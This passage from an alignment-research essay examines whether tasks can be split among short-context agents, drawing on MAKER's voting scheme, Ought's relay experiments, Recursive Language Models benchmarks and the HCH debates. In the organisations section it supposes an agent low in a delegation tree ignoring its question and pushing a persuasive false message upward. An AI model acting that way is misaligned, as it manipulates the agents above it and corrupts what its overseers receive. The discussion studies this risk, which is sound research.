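| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made every move correctly.

Voting works much worse on large pieces of a task, because two long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's cost formula, if each move is right 99.9% of the time, giving each agent 10,000 moves instead of one would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

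The agents also have to make different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, though, some moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model mistakes disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. MAKER reduces such shared errors by discarding answers that are very long or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confusion.

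If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting will almost certainly select the wrong one. This is a particular problem for HCH, because all the copies of Hugh share his misconceptions. Under Christiano's definition, the same question always gets the same answer, so voting adds nothing unless Hugh rewords the question. Memoisation can also spread a stored mistake to every branch that reuses it.

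Neither the width account nor the computation account predicts how often agents make mistakes, but both suggest that the Hanoi task should be easy to divide. Recording which peg each of the 20 disks is on takes about 32 bits, so the calculation needs little memory despite its million steps. Its graph, with one node per disk at each step, has a treewidth of a few dozen at most. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models the rule for choosing moves, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one.

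### Handing over an unfinished problem

Passing on the state of a problem is much harder when nobody knows how to solve it. Ought tested this with people before language models were good enough to take their place. In its Relay app (Ought, 2018), people took turns working on the same problem. Each person had a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, and left notes in a shared workspace for the next. Ought's relay programming experiment used puzzles like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs.

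Relay programming resembles Hubinger's chain of agents, who each take one step and pass on the whole tape. But the people in the relay had to work out from the notes what to do next, whereas Hubinger's agents follow the machine's rules.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a discussion on LessWrong, a participant described how much the notes mattered. One problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. Other problems came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. A better summary would help, but its writer has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows which ideas will matter.

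Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a later move from factored generation, in which participants broke down a task, to factored evaluation, in which they broke down the job of judging an expert's work. More than 60 people were working on these experiments, for a total of over 150 hours a week. Factored evaluation avoids part of the handover problem because the expert's finished answer gives participants something definite to ask about.

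Ought (2020) published results from this second approach in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Participants judged the steps of arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. They did no better than chance at telling the claims apart in the baseline, which had no levels of argument below the claim, but did better with one or two levels. They often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps, and the results were sensitive to how Ought combined their judgements.

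Both accounts predict part of the handover problem. On the width account, a message has to convey what matters about the variables two agents share, and on the computation account, it has to convey the working memory later steps need. Either could take ten pages to write down. But neither account predicts how much longer the notes become when the writer can't tell which details matter, or how much people will disagree about a short argument.

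### Keeping the input outside the context

Sometimes the missing context is an input that is too long to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment. The root model at first sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning. It then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call other models on the pieces.

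Because the code makes the calls, a short loop can start thousands of them. A model that had to write out every question would soon fill its context. The code stores the results in variables, and the root reads only the parts it needs. These variables act as pointers, so the system is closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helpers. Three of their tasks place very different demands on the input:

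- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers combine information from a few of 1,000 documents. The documents contain 6 to 11 million tokens, while GPT-5's context holds 272,000.
- OOLONG requires a model to label nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens and combine the labels.
- OOLONG-Pairs uses a text of 32,000 tokens and asks about nearly every pair of entries.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except that OOLONG-Pairs uses F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items in a list:

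| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored input, no helpers | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Helpers added little on BrowseComp-Plus, where most of the gain came from storing the input outside the context. They mattered more on OOLONG, where a model without them tends to search for keywords instead of reading each entry. The differences between one, two and three levels are uncertain because the samples were small, with 50 tasks for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs.

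Under both accounts, storing the input outside the context helps because an agent's context only has to hold the part of the input it reads. But OOLONG-Pairs fits the computation account better. If we treat each entry's label as an unknown and link every pair that a question compares, the graph is almost fully connected, and 1,000 entries form 499,500 pairs. However, each label depends only on its own entry, so helpers can assign the 1,000 labels separately and a program can compare them.

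Deeper recursion didn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder as both root and helper, the OOLONG score was 48.0 with one level of helpers, but 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to mistakes in the code Qwen3-Coder writes, which also occur at the extra levels.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found a similar pattern with other models. One level of helpers raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%. With a second level, models made endless further calls and returned badly formatted answers. Recursion also hurt DeepSeek on the easy task of finding one item in a large amount of unrelated text. Its accuracy dropped from 100% to 70%, and the time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Each condition had a single run of 20 questions, so these figures are rough.

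Yang and colleagues proved that a short-context model gains the most computing power when it can recurse to any depth. But for some current models, even a second level of helpers adds more errors than it removes.

### What makes something a subproblem?

An agent can delegate only if it can find a question worth asking. Rafael Harth, who has written about factored cognition, asks how solving a subproblem differs from thinking about the whole problem for an hour, since both teach us something new. He suggests that they differ in the length of the result, counting only the information that matters for the whole problem.

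After an hour of thinking about a chess position, a player may have many half-formed ideas that are hard to summarise. But if the player asks someone else to assess one bishop move, that person might just reply "that move is terrible", without having to pass on the analysis behind it.

Harth makes the same point about software. Suppose a company splits a 900,000-line program equally among three teams. Each team needs to know little more than its own 300,000 lines if the connections between the parts are simple, but it also has to understand much of the others' work if they are complicated.

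This criterion is close to the width account, which is about finding places where only a few variables connect two parts of a problem. But Harth counts the length of the answer, not the number of variables. A large set of shared variables can have a short description, as in the parity equations. A calculation can also have short answers, such as the contents of one cell, even when the original problem is densely connected. Harth's criterion therefore fits both accounts, but it doesn't give an agent a way to find a question with a short answer.

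### Why the next question depends on the last answer

Harth also explains why finding such questions might be hard for an agent with little time. We usually ask better questions as we come to understand a problem. In Harth's simple model, each answer increases our progress by a fixed fraction c, so after t questions our progress has been multiplied by

(1 + c)^t.

If each answer increases progress by 10%, ten answers multiply it by about 2.6, while 100 answers multiply it by almost 14,000. A person with only an hour may not get through enough rounds of asking and learning to reach the useful questions. Asking a helper for the best next question doesn't remove the difficulty, because the helper may need the same understanding to find it.

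The person could get more rounds by writing notes and asking a fresh copy to continue. But then the tree becomes a chain of copies, and every insight has to be written down well enough for the next copy to understand it. Harth calls this the translation problem. It makes skills that people learn from many examples especially hard to pass on.

These arguments are consistent with the theorem that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, because Hubinger's agents know the rules of the machine from the start and never have to discover a good question. Harth tentatively concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent unless it searched by brute force.

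Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail a test in which people who didn't know a subject, each with at most 30 minutes, had to do something about as hard as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, didn't expect a small group to manage this without additional tricks either, and didn't think Ought had expected it. Shah recalled that Ought had planned from early on to use larger trees, with stored answers and automatic ways of splitting questions. It had also chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety, so failure on them wouldn't show that factored cognition can't work.

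The amount of human labour required supports Shah's reply. In Ought's 15-minute thought experiment, two levels of delegation involve 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work on a single question, which would take about 17 weeks at 150 hours a week. But if small trees were always likely to fail on hard tasks, we can't infer from Ought's experiments whether large ones would succeed.

### Do organisations show that people can factor problems?

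In 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that people are bad at factoring problems and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than about a dozen people has seen this. One commenter replied that organisations regularly achieve things no individual could, often by dividing a job among several people, and that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more money.

Wentworth answered that a hundred people can obviously do more in a month than one person, since they work a hundred times as many hours. The relevant test is whether they can do more without anyone handling a large part of the problem alone. He also thought that success leads companies to hire, more than hiring leads to success. His example was Instagram, which he recalled had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

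He accepted that some problems divide well, such as those handled by assembly lines and competitive markets. But he objected to relying on factorisation for AI alignment, which would require people to split almost every subproblem they met. A single important subproblem that nobody could divide might spoil the result. Voting on each step wouldn't solve this, because the agents would have no good split to vote for.

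Another commenter doubted that we can learn much about HCH from the failures of companies, because employees have different interests, while copies of one person share values and can supply unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared goals and still found it hard to coordinate. Even people who want the same thing need to find out which piece of work was useful and how much a request would burden someone else.

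He also described an error that a large tree might make worse. An agent near the bottom could ignore its question and claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the agents above may pass it on even if it is false. Since a tree with exponentially many agents produces a huge number of messages, the ones that reach the top may be those best at persuading agents to repeat them.

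Neither side had much direct evidence about short-context agents. Employees usually spend months learning about their work, so a successful company doesn't show that people with 15 minutes each could do the same. Companies also tend to choose problems they can divide, so the problems they solve are a poor sample of problems in general.

### Can language models find the split?

Experiments with language models test this more directly, because researchers can compare a model that finds its own split with one that receives help. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems called LongCoT-mini. One version worked alone, another could store the input and call helpers, and a third also received hints about how to divide the problems. Their scores, in percent, were:

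| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse with helpers than alone, but better than alone once it received the hints. So a useful split existed, but the model often failed to find or use it without the hints. The researchers knew that the problems in LongCoT-mini could be divided because they consist of smaller problems that depend on one another, but we can't assume this of open questions.

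Models can learn something about splitting from examples. On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-5's instructions, which improved both its first split and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. GPT-5 often recovered from a poor first split, but a good one still raised its chance of success.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also let models choose the split. Some agents proposed ways to divide each calculation, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, the methods for splitting multiplication are well known, so the model may have learned them in training. For other problems, the paper leaves open whether a suitable decomposition exists and whether finding it would take too much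 computation.

The width account predicts part of the difficulty of finding the split, because finding the best tree decomposition is NP-complete even when the variable graph is known. It doesn't explain how an agent would turn an open question into variables and constraints. The computation account doesn't predict any such difficulty, because its proofs start with a machine that already solves the problem.
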